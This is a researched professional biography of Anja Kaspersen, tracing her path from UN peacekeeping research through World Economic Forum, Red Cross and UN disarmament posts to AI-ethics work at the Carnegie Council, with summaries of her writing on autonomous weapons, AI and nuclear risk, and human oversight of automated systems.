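# Anja Kaspersen: a professional biography

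## How did a Norwegian diplomat come to work on artificial intelligence?

Anja Kaspersen is a Norwegian former diplomat who works on AI governance, the laws, standards, institutions and practices that guide how people make and use artificial intelligence. She spent the first part of her career on United Nations peacekeeping. She began writing about AI in the mid-2010s at the World Economic Forum, the Geneva organisation that runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders.

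Her published biographies give few dates, so several of these are approximate:

- Before about 2006 (order and years uncertain): desk officer for peace operations at the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs; a post in the UN's peacekeeping department
- 2004–2005, possibly longer: researcher, and at some point director of the UN programme, at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI) in Oslo
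- About 2006–2008: manager of a foreign ministry project on peace operations
- Before 2014 (years uncertain): other diplomatic work, including relations with Southeast Asia and China
- 2014 to 2016 or later: head of geopolitics and international security at the World Economic Forum
- Late 2010s (years uncertain): at the International Committee of the Red Cross, head of strategic engagement and new technologies; then director of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs in Geneva
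- Some part of 2019–2024: co-leader of the Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs
- At present (start date uncertain): a director at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also publishes technical standards

### Education and diplomatic career

Kaspersen holds a Master of Science degree from the London School of Economics, and in 2017 she entered an executive programme at IMD, a business school in Lausanne. Before London she studied philosophy, ethics and anthropology, according to the AI Speakers Agency's *Anja Kaspersen*, a profile that calls for some caution because its purpose is to win her speaking engagements. The anthropology is consistent with an older, undated profile, *Anja Therese Kaspersen*, from the Peace Operations Training Institute, which runs distance courses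 for peacekeepers. That profile lists anthropology among her specialities, along with peacekeeping and UN reform. It ends with a list of institutions, including the University of California and an education centre in Indonesia, but does not indicate whether she studied or worked there.

When the Peace Operations Training Institute published the profile, Kaspersen was running the foreign ministry's project on peace operations. She had already been a desk officer in the ministry, directed the UN programme at NUPI, a research institute, and worked in the Best Practices Section of the UN peacekeeping department, the office that collects lessons from past missions.

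How long she served as a diplomat is less clear. The AI Speakers Agency says she spent two decades at the ministry. But an older World Economic Forum biography lists her at the Forum from 2014, and she had spent time at NUPI and the UN before that, so the two decades probably include leave or secondments.

Her ministry work also covered oceans policy, African affairs and relations with China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Some accounts connect her with Norway's formal partnership with ASEAN. She may have helped with the early work, but others finished the negotiation, as she had already moved to the Forum when ASEAN made Norway a "sectoral dialogue partner" in August 2015.

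### The peace-operations papers

Kaspersen spent at least four years working on why "integrated" UN peace operations are so hard to carry out. An integrated operation is an attempt to make all the UN bodies in a country work to one political plan, under one senior official, the Special Representative of the Secretary-General. When a war ends and the UN sends in soldiers and police, its aid and development agencies are often there already, and they will stay after the soldiers leave. Each of these bodies has its own budget, mandate and superiors at headquarters.

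The foreign ministries of Norway and Sweden commissioned her first long paper on security and development, *Transition Management* (Kaspersen, 2004). In it, she argued that diplomats had come to accept that the two depend on each other, but that the UN still managed them separately. Her clearest example came from Iraq and Afghanistan, where donors hurried to rebuild roads and factories, often with imported labour, and gave no thought to the demobilised fighters who had just lost their only income. She also thought the UN had skipped a basic question, "transition to what?", and that its member states, many of them authoritarian, had never agreed on what kind of state a mission should leave behind.

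Kaspersen wanted the Security Council's working group on peacekeeping, which had become marginal, to be a standing "clearing house" that would gather warnings of renewed fighting and keep track of available staff and equipment. She wanted civilian teams that could deploy as fast as military ones. She also wanted a proper capacity for analysis in the UN Secretariat, which she thought had plenty of information but too little ability to make sense of it. Yet she complained that the UN created another coordinating body every time it took up the problem of coordination. Her clearing house comes close to repeating that habit, though she proposed building it from an existing group.

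Espen Barth Eide, who has since served as Norway's foreign minister, directed that project and reappears at nearly every later stage of Kaspersen's path to artificial intelligence. *International Policing and the Rule of Law* (Kaspersen, Eide and Hansen, 2004), in the same NUPI series, makes a related case about police and courts, arguing that development work is futile where violence keeps recurring.

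A year later Denmark's mission to the UN paid for a study of how this looked from the field. In *The United Nations and Civilian Crisis Management*, Kaspersen and Sending (2005) drew on visits to UN operations, mainly in Burundi and Sudan, and described an organisation preoccupied with itself. One member of a UN country team told them that coordination meetings alone could fill a ten-hour working day. In Burundi the UN had divided its development plan among several thematic groups, and officials there said that only the HIV/AIDS group, which had existed long before the plan, really worked.

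From this, Kaspersen and Sending concluded that the UN split its work among too many separate agencies and made too many decisions in New York. They wanted one strategy and one line of authority at headquarters, and far more power for the people in the country concerned. Field offices could use that power well, they argued, only if headquarters first stopped pulling them in different directions. They thought coordination could not achieve this, because a coordinator has no authority over anyone's budget and nobody answers to the coordinator for results. They also refused to blame weak leaders, since a sound organisation should not depend on lucky appointments. Their evidence was thin for so large a reform. It came from interviews in a handful of places, mostly with UN insiders, and they called their own work a snapshot.

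Kaspersen was also one of four people whom the UN's committee of humanitarian agencies hired in October 2004 to study integrated missions. The team visited six operations, from Liberia to Sudan. *Report on Integrated Missions*, by Eide, Kaspersen and colleagues, found that hardly anyone agreed on what an integrated mission was, and advised against a standard model. It held that "form must follow function", meaning that planners should first decide what a mission is for and then join up only the parts that need it. Disarming fighters and finding them civilian work does need joining up, because soldiers start the job, development agencies finish it, and the two draw on different budgets.

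The same team openly acknowledged the problems with integration. A mission that backs a transitional government has taken a side, while the aid workers attached to it need every side's trust to reach people in danger. UN human rights officers may have to both help and criticise a government whose ministers are responsible for killings. Leaving decisions to local leaders, which everyone recommends, may strengthen the people who started the war. Eide and colleagues did not claim to resolve these conflicts, but they suggested that for some humanitarian agencies integration makes more sense after a peace agreement than during the fighting. *The UN & Integrated Missions* (Osland, 2005) records that about 150 people met in Oslo in May 2005 to debate the recommendations.

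By 2008 Kaspersen had grown more sceptical about reform from the top. In 2005 she had wanted UN headquarters to put itself in order first, but she was no longer willing to wait for that. With Kathleen Jennings she wrote the opening and closing articles of the August 2008 issue of *International Peacekeeping*, *Introduction: Integration Revisited* (Jennings and Kaspersen, 2008) and *Integration going forward* (Jennings and Kaspersen, 2008). *Integration going forward* reviewed the setbacks and recommended that, for the time being, the UN leave integration and the decisions about it to the field as far as possible.

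*The UN's Reforms* (Campbell and Kaspersen, 2008), a third article in the issue, helps to explain the change. It reviews four sets of integration reforms between 1997 and 2007 and concludes that they made the UN neither more efficient nor more effective. The agencies had no reason to cooperate, because each kept its own funding, rules and mandate and feared that integration would cost it money or stop it doing its job. Where cooperation did succeed, it was because of outstanding individuals, the same dependence on luck that Kaspersen and Sending had warned about. Campbell and Kaspersen proposed changing the incentives, above all by funding the UN's work in a country as a whole.

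The ministry project she had managed ended the same year, after two years of field visits and seminars. In October, Norway gave the UN's Deputy Secretary-General the final report, the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementing United Nations Multidimensional and Integrated Peace Operations* (2008). According to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Integration*, the Secretary-General reaffirmed in 2008 that integration was the guiding principle wherever the UN has both a country team and a political mission or multidimensional peacekeeping force. That decision is hard to credit to any one study.

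### The World Economic Forum and the turn to AI

None of these papers concerns computers. That changed at the World Economic Forum, where Kaspersen led the work on geopolitics and international security from 2014. A 2015 byline gives her title as "Head of International Security", while the Forum's current biography, *Anja Kaspersen*, gives it as "Senior Director for Geopolitics and International Security". Eide was also at the Forum, as head of its Centre for Global Strategies and a member of its managing board. There is no record of whether he recruited her, but by 2015 the two had been writing together for more than ten years.

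Her articles for the Forum in this period covered AI, but also aviation security, inequality and the deadlock over non-proliferation that awaited the next UN Secretary-General. The Forum's main theme at the time was what its founder, Klaus Schwab, called the Fourth Industrial Revolution, the merging of digital, physical and biological technologies. Because she was in charge of international security there, she could hardly avoid asking how it would affect war.

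Eide and Kaspersen took up that question in November 2015, in the World Economic Forum article *The dark side of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. Until recently, they wrote, doing damage on a very large scale required an army or an organisation able to build something like a nuclear weapon. Only states had those, so the tools for preventing catastrophe, from treaties to deterrence, were meant for dealing with states. Cheap new technology was now spreading the same power to small groups. The article summarises conversations with experts and lists autonomous weapons as one of eight dangers, alongside cyberattacks, crowded orbits and home genetic engineering.

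An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Eide and Kaspersen mostly raised open questions about such weapons. They asked whether two armies of robots could ever reach a stable stand-off if one software upgrade or hack might reverse the balance of power overnight. They also drew on game theory to suggest that designers would want fighting robots to be unpredictable to the enemy, which might make them unpredictable to their own side too. They looked for remedies in shared ethical guidelines for engineers, lessons from nuclear non-proliferation and, above all, a "platform" where governments, companies and researchers could discuss such risks, because they thought treaties would come too slowly.

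Seven months later, AI had become Kaspersen's main subject. In June 2016 she argued in *We're on the brink of an artificial intelligence arms race* that the AI of the day was already enough to worry about, setting aside both the killer computers of film and the view that dangerous AI was decades away. With a small drone, a gun, a good camera and face-recognition software slightly better than the best then available, she wrote, one could in theory build a machine that flies over a crowd, looks for particular faces and shoots, all without general intelligence.

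The arms race of the title had two sources, rivalry between states and commerce. American, Chinese and Russian forces were putting money into AI and robotics, and the United States had an explicit strategy for keeping its technological lead. She expected the result to be less stable than the Cold War, because nobody could predict how opposing AI systems would behave when they met. Meanwhile, drones were improving because companies wanted to deliver parcels, and face recognition was improving because shops wanted to spot good customers. Armies were losing their best engineers to firms like Google. Once the parts are on general sale, a terrorist group can buy them, and it may be willing to use a weapon that is only 80 per cent ready when a regular army might not.

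She acknowledged that autonomous weapons might spare soldiers' lives, and that commanders would be under some moral pressure to use a machine that distinguished civilians from fighters more reliably than a frightened recruit. But leaders who risk only robots may also go to war more readily. She did not think human supervision was a sufficient safeguard, because tests of self-driving cars had shown that people stop paying attention when they watch over a system that normally runs itself.

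Kaspersen again proposed a global platform, open to companies as well as governments, to monitor new technologies and recommend how to address their security risks. She also borrowed a distinction from the scholars Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach between "hard governance," meaning laws and regulators, and "soft governance," meaning industry initiatives, laboratory standards, certification and insurance conditions. Soft governance is faster to change and can apply across borders. She wanted more of it but conceded that it is difficult to enforce, so serious harms would still require laws. Wallach later became her partner at the Carnegie Council.

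Kaspersen's peacekeeping research is easy to recognise here. In 2005 she and her co-authors had called the UN "stove-piped", meaning that each part worked in its own closed channel while the problems ran across all of them. In 2016 she used the same word for the regulation of technology, and argued that the worst dangers lay where technologies meet. Her proposal, a shared platform for people who do not normally answer to one another, has the same root. The Forum is itself a platform of roughly this kind. Her own UN work had exposed a weakness in the proposal. Campbell and Kaspersen had found that agencies do not cooperate without a reason to, and the 2016 article gives companies and armies little reason to disclose their capabilities to a global platform.

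In a third article, *10 trends for the future of warfare* (November 2016), Kaspersen, Eide and Shetler-Jones took a still broader view, suggesting that AI might affect conflict most through society. Social media algorithms could radicalise people inside closed circles, and automation could leave young people without work in countries ill prepared for it, where leaders might direct the resulting anger at a foreign enemy. Philip Shetler-Jones also had a background in peacekeeping, and his article *Intelligence in integrated UN peacekeeping missions* (2008) had appeared in the same journal issue as Kaspersen's articles on integration.

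Their most striking example concerns nuclear deterrence. A country that considers destroying a nuclear-armed enemy has to expect the enemy's submarines to survive and strike back. If swarms of undersea drones could find and disable those submarines, the fear of retaliation would fade, and a surprise attack might begin to look feasible. This was a thought experiment, and the three authors did not estimate when such drones might exist. But they also argued that a state may be tempted to use a lead it expects to be short, so even doubt about whether the submarines would survive could be dangerous.

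Kaspersen and colleagues called for laws together with faster soft governance, as the June article had. They were a little more specific about the soft governance, adding the kind of review that academics had set up to approve potentially dangerous research before it starts. Their most far-reaching question was who should provide security. Private firms now had much of the talent and money (Uber had hired away a team of robotics researchers from Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, which set back a Pentagon project), and they asked whether defensive alliances might one day include members that are not states. All three Forum pieces are essays based on expert opinion and conference talk, with much less evidence behind them than the field studies of 2005.

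The forecasts in Kaspersen's June 2016 article have aged unevenly. She thought superintelligence might still be many decades off, if it was possible at all, a timescale that now looks dated. But the arms race soon stopped being speculative. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, citing their military uses. In the war in Ukraine, both armies have come to depend on cheap drones, many of them built from commercial parts and some able to steer themselves to a target in the last stretch of flight. Diplomats have moved more slowly. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, more than seven years after her article, and it set no binding limits.

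## What did she do at the Red Cross and in UN disarmament?

In 2016 Kaspersen moved to another Geneva organisation, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which protects victims of war and promotes the laws of war. She became its head of strategic engagement and new technologies. A speaker page from the International Telecommunication Union dates the post from 2016, and her biography for Applied Machine Learning Days, a Swiss conference, lists her at the UN from 2017. She therefore spent less than two years at the ICRC, and perhaps only a few months.

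### New technology at the Red Cross

The ICRC's staff visit prisoners of war, trace missing people and bring food and medical care to places that few other organisations can reach. The Geneva Conventions, the core treaties of the laws of war, give it a formal role, but it cannot force anyone to let it in. So it depends on every side, including armed groups, believing that it is neutral and will keep what it learns confidential.

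*Role of digital technologies in humanitarian law, policy and action*, an article in the ICRC's journal, describes two ways digital technology affects this work. Aid organisations increasingly rely on technology companies, whose products can also spread hatred and forged videos or contribute indirectly to the fighting. Armies also use digital tools as weapons, so lawyers have to work out how rules written for bombs and shells apply to attacks on targets such as a hospital's computers.

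Kaspersen's work covered the ICRC's own digital transformation, cyber and data security, and AI. The World Economic Forum describes the job as helping the organisation understand what such technologies meant for its humanitarian mandate.

Her main publication from the post, *The digital transformation of the humanitarian sector* (ICRC, 2016), is about data. She wrote it with Charlotte Lindsey-Curtet, the ICRC's director of communication and information management, and they compared aid agencies to taxi companies before Uber. Seven in ten young Syrians had a smartphone, they wrote, and refugees who reached safety soon asked where they could charge one. They thought refugees might soon prove their identity online, describe what they needed and receive money straight from a donor, which could make large agencies that prided themselves on having staff on the ground look out of date. They wanted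 the agencies to change before somebody else forced them to, but they spent most of the article on what could go wrong.

Suppose a hungry man reaches a refugee camp and has to give his fingerprints and an iris scan in exchange for food. Years later he lives in a country that passes a law claiming access to the agency's files, and the security services use his fingerprints to look up his ethnicity and movements. The agency has ended up helping the police with data it collected to feed people. Or suppose somebody tracks an aid worker's phone, and the next day a drone destroys the house she visited. Her organisation may only have neglected its data security, but the neighbours will no longer trust it. Kaspersen had seen aid workers lose trust in a similar way in 2005, when they were attached to UN missions that had taken a side, but now a tracked phone could be enough to destroy that trust.

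Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet also expected warring parties to attack the reputations of aid agencies. If an agency set up a website where civilians could report attacks, a hacker might fill it with false reports and change the world's view of who was attacking whom. They thought agencies neglected such risks because donors wanted efficiency and did not press for spending on security, and because no agency likes to admit being hacked. They called for common standards for collecting, sharing and storing data in a crisis.

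The article consists mostly of imagined cases and does not answer hard questions, such as how to protect the data of refugees who do not know they are at risk. But the danger was real, and in January 2022 the ICRC announced that hackers had accessed the personal data of more than 515,000 people, many separated from their families by war, migration or disaster. Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet had feared that agencies would be reluctant to disclose breaches, but the ICRC disclosed this one itself.

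AI hardly comes up in the article, apart from a mention of chatbots that spread propaganda. Kaspersen also discussed technology in aid work in *Digitally transforming the humanitarian industry*, a piece for the World Economic Forum that is listed on the Forum's page *Charlotte Lindsey-Curtet*. The ICRC has since appointed Philippe Stoll as a diplomat to the technology industry, though nothing connects his job directly with hers. Red Cross Red Crescent Magazine interviewed him in *The brave new world of tech-plomacy* (2023).

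### A double post at the UN

Kaspersen next became director of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) in Geneva and Deputy Secretary-General of the Conference on Disarmament. UN Geneva's annual report for 2019 lists her in both posts. UNODA is the part of the UN Secretariat that supports disarmament talks and treaties. One person holds both posts because UNODA's Geneva branch provides the Conference's staff. Kaspersen was deputy to the Conference's Secretary-General, who also heads the UN's Geneva office, not to the UN Secretary-General in New York.

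Her exact dates in office are uncertain. She was still in office in December 2019, and a biography for a 2021 Stavros Niarchos Foundation conference calls her the former director. The head of the Geneva office announced Tim Caughley's 2006 appointment to the same two posts in a public notice, *Information Circular No. 25* (Ordzhonikidze, 2006), which gave his starting date and grade (D-2, the higher of the UN's two director grades). No such notice for Kaspersen seems to be public.

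The Conference on Disarmament is the standing forum in which 65 states negotiate disarmament treaties. It has not produced one since the 1990s, when it negotiated the ban on nuclear tests. India refused to accept that text in 1996, so the treaty's supporters had to take it to the UN General Assembly for adoption.

The Conference decides everything by consensus, including procedure. Each year its members have to agree on a programme of work before they can negotiate anything, and one objection can stop them. For decades the leading candidate for a new treaty has been a ban on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Pakistan has blocked it, arguing that the ban would lock in India's larger stocks. Other states have held out for progress on subjects that matter more to them, such as weapons in space. By 2007 the deadlock was one of the setbacks behind the creation of a new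 post, High Representative for Disarmament, according to the news site Brazzil.

A serious argument for the consensus rule is that nuclear powers are unlikely to stay in a forum that can outvote them, and a treaty they ignore does not remove any warheads. In July 2017, the year Kaspersen arrived, 122 states voted outside the Conference to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No country that has such weapons has joined it, but the Conference has not removed any warheads under the consensus rule either.

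Kaspersen could do little about this. Her staff prepared meetings, kept the records and advised the Conference's president, a role that passes to another member state every four weeks. The secretariat has no vote and cannot start negotiations without the members' agreement. The UN coordinators she had criticised in 2005 had much the same weakness. In 2018 the members agreed to set up five subsidiary bodies for discussion, but in 2019 they could not agree to continue them. New weapons technologies were among the Conference's subjects in 2018 (UN Geneva, 2018).

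She had more freedom in public advocacy. International Gender Champions, a network of senior officials, pointed out that in August 2019 four women led the UN's disarmament work for the first time. They were Kaspersen, her superior Tatiana Valovaya, the High Representative Izumi Nakamitsu, and Renata Dwan, who ran the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. At a typical disarmament meeting, only about a quarter of the participants were women. Kaspersen had joined the network, and in her pledge she promised to support equal participation and a greater diversity of views, and to narrow the gap between disarmament policy and fields such as science and technology. The last promise has less to do with gender, but it describes much of her other public work in the post.

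### Biological weapons

Much of her office's work supported existing treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors to check that states comply. A small unit in UNODA's Geneva branch organises the treaty's meetings and helps states carry it out. As with the Conference, only member states can make decisions in the discussions that staff arrange.

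The Convention also had no permanent body to follow developments in biology. To help fill that gap, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security began bringing scientists to Geneva to brief the diplomats, and UNODA became a co-sponsor in 2019. Kaspersen spoke at the opening on 2 December that year, and Shearer, Montague and colleagues (2020) printed her remarks in *2019 Global Forum on Scientific Advances Important to the Biological Weapons Convention*.

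She described her office's work, including five regional workshops on science and technology. The office had also brought 20 young scientists from developing countries to Geneva in August to attend a meeting of the treaty's experts and then spend two days discussing the science among themselves. The European Union had paid for both projects. She listed three ways science could help the treaty: preparing for outbreaks, safeguarding the peaceful uses of biology, and building the capacity to review new research.

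Her speech was short and courteous, and no government in the room had reason to object to it. Four weeks later, China reported the first cluster of cases of what became known as Covid-19. Pandemic preparedness was a standard theme at such meetings, so her remarks were not a prediction. The French ambassador, Yann Hwang, who also spoke at the opening, was more specific, citing a warning that a fast-moving pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people. States have moved slowly on her third point. In August 2026, the treaty's support unit and UNIDIR were still discussing how to design a lasting system of scientific advice, according to UNIDIR (2026).

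### AI and nuclear risk

Kaspersen's most substantial writing on AI from these years is a chapter in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), edited by Vincent Boulanin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The book grew out of a workshop in May 2018. She wrote the chapter with Chris King, who headed UNODA's science and technology unit, according to SIPRI's page for the book. The views in the chapter are their own and not the UN's, according to a note.

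Kaspersen and King began with the danger she had outlined in 2016, that drones might expose the submarines a country relies on to strike back. They extended this concern to missiles on lorries, which machine learning could identify in the huge amount of data that long-range drones collect, and added the threat of cyberattack. If a state prepares to disable enemy missiles before launch, its rival may fire them in a crisis to avoid losing them.

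They also worried that as machines shorten the time between seeing a threat and responding to it, commanders have less time to discover a false alarm. Adding autonomy to the nuclear weapon itself, as Russia appeared to be considering with its underwater drone Poseidon, might produce a weapon that nobody can call back after launch. A country that cannot keep up in military AI might also conclude that a nuclear bomb is the more achievable deterrent.

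During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up hotlines, launch notifications and treaties as safeguards against nuclear war. Kaspersen and King pointed out that these safeguards were breaking down and that the new technologies had no equivalent yet. Diplomats in the main nuclear forums had barely begun to discuss these technologies, beyond some references to hacking. Kaspersen and King held that only abolishing nuclear weapons would end the danger, but they also proposed more modest steps. States should tell one another how they were building AI into their forces, and should agree not to interfere with one another's command systems. These would at first be political promises, because treaties take too long. Companies and engineers should join the discussion, and disarmament bodies should have technical advisers, as the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons already does.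 They also suggested codes of conduct for developers, a form of the "soft governance" Kaspersen had discussed in her 2016 articles.

More unusually for her, Kaspersen also argued that AI could aid disarmament. States hesitate to give up weapons when they cannot check that others are doing the same, and she and King thought software could help with the checking. Researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley, had applied machine learning to earthquake monitoring to distinguish nuclear tests from other tremors. Image recognition and better satellite pictures could let smaller states and private groups do work that once required a superpower's equipment. Blockchains, shared digital records that are hard to alter unnoticed, might make it harder to divert sensitive goods to a secret weapons programme. Kaspersen and King presented all these uses as promising but immature.

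In his summary of the book, Boulanin describes a weakness in the proposals for openness. AI is software, so rivals cannot count it as they count missiles, and a state could publish its plans for military AI without convincing anyone that it was telling the truth. Kaspersen and King did not explain how to solve this problem. They were also less definite than S. M. Amadae and Shahar Avin, who argue elsewhere in the book that states should keep machine learning and autonomy out of nuclear command systems. A government could write that rule into its purchasing policy without waiting for its rivals. As serving UN officials, Kaspersen and King may have felt less free to tell nuclear powers what to buy, even with a disclaimer.

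Kaspersen and King had hoped that the 2020 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take up these risks. The pandemic delayed it until 2022, and it ended without an agreed document. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was roughly the kind of political statement the chapter had recommended, though narrower. The following March, SIPRI (2025) still found gaps in the governance of AI and nuclear weapons.

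### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The talks closest in subject to Kaspersen's 2016 article on an AI arms race took place in Geneva, but outside the Conference on Disarmament. They were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members put autonomous weapons on their agenda in 2013 and held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in November 2017.

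In 2019 the treaty's members adopted eleven guiding principles. They agreed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review new weapons for legality. The principles are not binding and don't specify how much control a person must have over an attack. UNODA's Geneva branch supplied the secretariat for these talks too, but governments produced the principles, and nothing suggests that Kaspersen shaped them. That spring, she and King wrote that the talks had produced nothing binding and might not for some time.

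In 2023 the treaty's members asked the expert group to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature" (mandate reproduced in UNODA, 2025), so that states could sign up whether or not they wanted a treaty. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed to start negotiating rules. The treaty's 128 members also decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the proposal. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. On 21 November 2026 the members settled for two more years of talks to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Nakamitsu,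 who had been High Representative throughout Kaspersen's time in Geneva, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding deal that year.

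## What did she do and argue at the Carnegie Council?

After the UN, Kaspersen became a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a New York nonprofit that Andrew Carnegie founded in 1914. The Council publishes work and holds events on the ethics of world politics. It is separate from the better-known Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, which Carnegie had founded in 1910. At the Council she worked with Wendell Wallach, the Yale ethicist whose distinction between hard and soft governance she had borrowed in 2016.

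### The Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative

Kaspersen and Wallach led the Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative (AIEI), which set out to understand how AI affects equality and to propose ways of spreading its benefits to everyone, according to the Carnegie Council (2021). Wallach did not want to repeat the work of the many groups already working on AI ethics. He explained at a Council event, *Ética, gobernanza y tecnologías emergentes* (2021), that equality gave him and Kaspersen a "leverage point". Every choice about technology has downsides, he argued, and the same people tend to bear them, often without a say in the choice.

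AIEI published articles and podcasts, ran workshops and had an advisory board of more than 40 people. Some were computer scientists, such as Francesca Rossi of IBM and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Others had worked at the UN, as Kaspersen had, including Jean-Marie Guéhenno, its former head of peacekeeping, and Michael Møller, the former head of its Geneva office.

The Council's page, *Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative*, dates AIEI from 2019 to 2024, but Kaspersen wrote in 2023 that it dated from 2020. Wallach's fellowship also ran from 2020 to 2024, and the first podcast came out in December 2020. At the 2021 event, Wallach recalled settling on the idea "almost two years ago" with Joel Rosenthal, the Council's president. At the time, they were planning a congress on AI governance (ICGAI) in Prague for May 2020, which they cancelled because of the pandemic. A smaller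 version took place online in 2021, and ICGAI lists Kaspersen among the speakers. The Council may be counting the preparations for Prague as AIEI's first year.

The biographies also differ on who founded AIEI. In Kaspersen's World Economic Forum biography, she and Wallach founded it together. In *Wendell Wallach*, his biography on a podcast site, he founded it and directed it with her. The second version fits better with what Wallach said in 2021, when Kaspersen was on the panel with him. He described the conversations with Rosenthal and the planning in Prague, and then said, "We brought in Anja Kaspersen." But she arrived before AIEI had published much, so calling her a "co-founder" is generous but not unreasonable.

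Kaspersen hosted many of the podcasts. Her first guest was Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who talked about internet access. Bogdan-Martin became head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, in 2023. Another early guest was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. A month after that episode, Kaspersen complained that AI researchers were vilifying people who spoke about the technology's limits, and said AIEI should give such people a platform. The last episode on her Carnegie Council profile, with the AI researcher Sara Hooker, is from 31 July 2024. AIEI ended that year, and the Council has not said why.

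### What was wrong with AI ethics

By 2021, companies, governments and international bodies had issued many principles for AI. Kaspersen and Wallach thought these principles had made very little difference, and they gave three reasons in *Why Are We Failing at the Ethics of AI?* (2021).

Kaspersen and Wallach's first criticism was that the discussion was too narrow. It usually dealt with how companies build and deploy a system, but many of the problems start earlier, when someone decides what the system is for. A narrow discussion also makes "ethics washing" easier. For example, a company might publish a careful privacy policy for its hiring software and never ask whether software should be ranking applicants. They added that ethical work continues after a decision, because every option leaves somebody's concerns unmet and the people in charge have to keep dealing with those concerns.

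Their second complaint was that the talk had not led to action. They said officials were buying systems they did not understand, "blinded by what is on offer rather than what the problem requires". Such a system might find correlations in medical or employment records very well without identifying what caused them.

Third, the debate had stayed among academics. Most people learned about AI from films and from headlines about research on distant existential risks, and heard little about systems already affecting them. Kaspersen and Wallach wanted more civic education and a shared, plainer vocabulary. In January 2022 they published a shorter version of the article with the Forum as *We're failing at the ethics of AI*, adding the example of biased software that police use to predict crime.

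The article names hardly any systems or companies, which makes it hard to judge how common these failures were. Its treatment of existential risk is also dated. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kaspersen and Wallach seem to have shifted their view somewhat too. Later that year they wrote with the computer scientist Anka Reuel that the split between short-term and long-term risks had hindered public debate, and they called for a body that would assess both.

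### The human on the loop

The day before that first article appeared, the Council published *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), which Kaspersen wrote with Kobi Leins, a specialist in technology and international law. Engineers call a human "in the loop" if they can halt the system. A human "on the loop" supervises it and can step in, but does not approve each action. Leins and Kaspersen thought policymakers had adopted the second phrase to move people further from the machine, and they doubted that the supervisor could do the job.

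Two of their seven points are about understanding. The "loop" is the whole system, including its sensors, old data, software and moving parts, and no single person understands all of it. Very few people can check running code. Three more points are about attention and time. People get bored watching a machine that normally works, as Kaspersen had noted about self-driving cars in 2016. Many systems act too fast for anyone to object, and a supervisor far away also has to cope with network delays and missing information. The last two points are about the supervisors themselves. They tend to come from a narrow group that may not represent the people affected, and they will lose the skill to question the system as automation spreads.

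Leins and Kaspersen use the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. He correctly judged that it was a malfunction. They give him 30 minutes to decide, but that is closer to the missiles' flight time, and he had less because his superiors needed time to respond. Still, he had minutes, whereas a modern automated system may act in milliseconds. If such a system had launched a counterattack by itself, a supervisor who knew everything Petrov knew could still have been too late to stop it.

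Petrov's case strongly supports their point about time but fits their first two less well. He did not need to understand the whole system or read its code. The computer reported only five missiles, and he reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more. He had some time, an independent reason to doubt the machine and the authority to act on that doubt. A bank official reviewing a loan refusal could have all three. The argument is therefore strongest for fast systems such as missile defences, and weaker for the many uses of AI in which a decision can wait a day.

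Leins and Kaspersen wanted people to ask first whether a task should be automated at all, and to involve experts from several fields throughout a system's life. They did not want machines left to run without a supervisor. Kaspersen had given a talk that September at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. According to the Council's summary, *Ethics and Fairness in AI* (2021), she insisted that humans are in control of AI and warned against treating its course as inevitable. This fits with her argument with Leins, because society can decide whether to build a system even if nobody can control it once it is running.

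Others have since made similar complaints. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, warns that people who use the phrase "in the loop" often don't say which loop they mean. Kahn (2025) makes the complaint in her title, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. Yet the phrases are still common in law and policy. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, notes that even the White House uses "in the loop" in its policy on nuclear weapons. DiNapoli argues for "meaningful human control", but Leins and Kaspersen had told readers to challenge that phrase too, by asking what it means for the particular system.

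### The call for a reset

Two months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Kaspersen and Wallach published *Now is the Moment for a Systemic Reset of AI and Technology Governance* (2023). They argued that AI ethicists kept asking how AI would change what it means to be human and how to balance its benefits against its harms, but gave too little attention to who wins and who loses.

Their answer was mostly economic. They wrote that workers in earlier industrial revolutions received part of the gains from machinery through better jobs and wages, but that all the gains from automating a job now go to the owners of capital. They suggested that governments consider taxes to discourage firms from replacing workers, ways to compensate people who lose their jobs, and limits on using AI to manipulate people. They also wanted research to move towards tools that help people work together.

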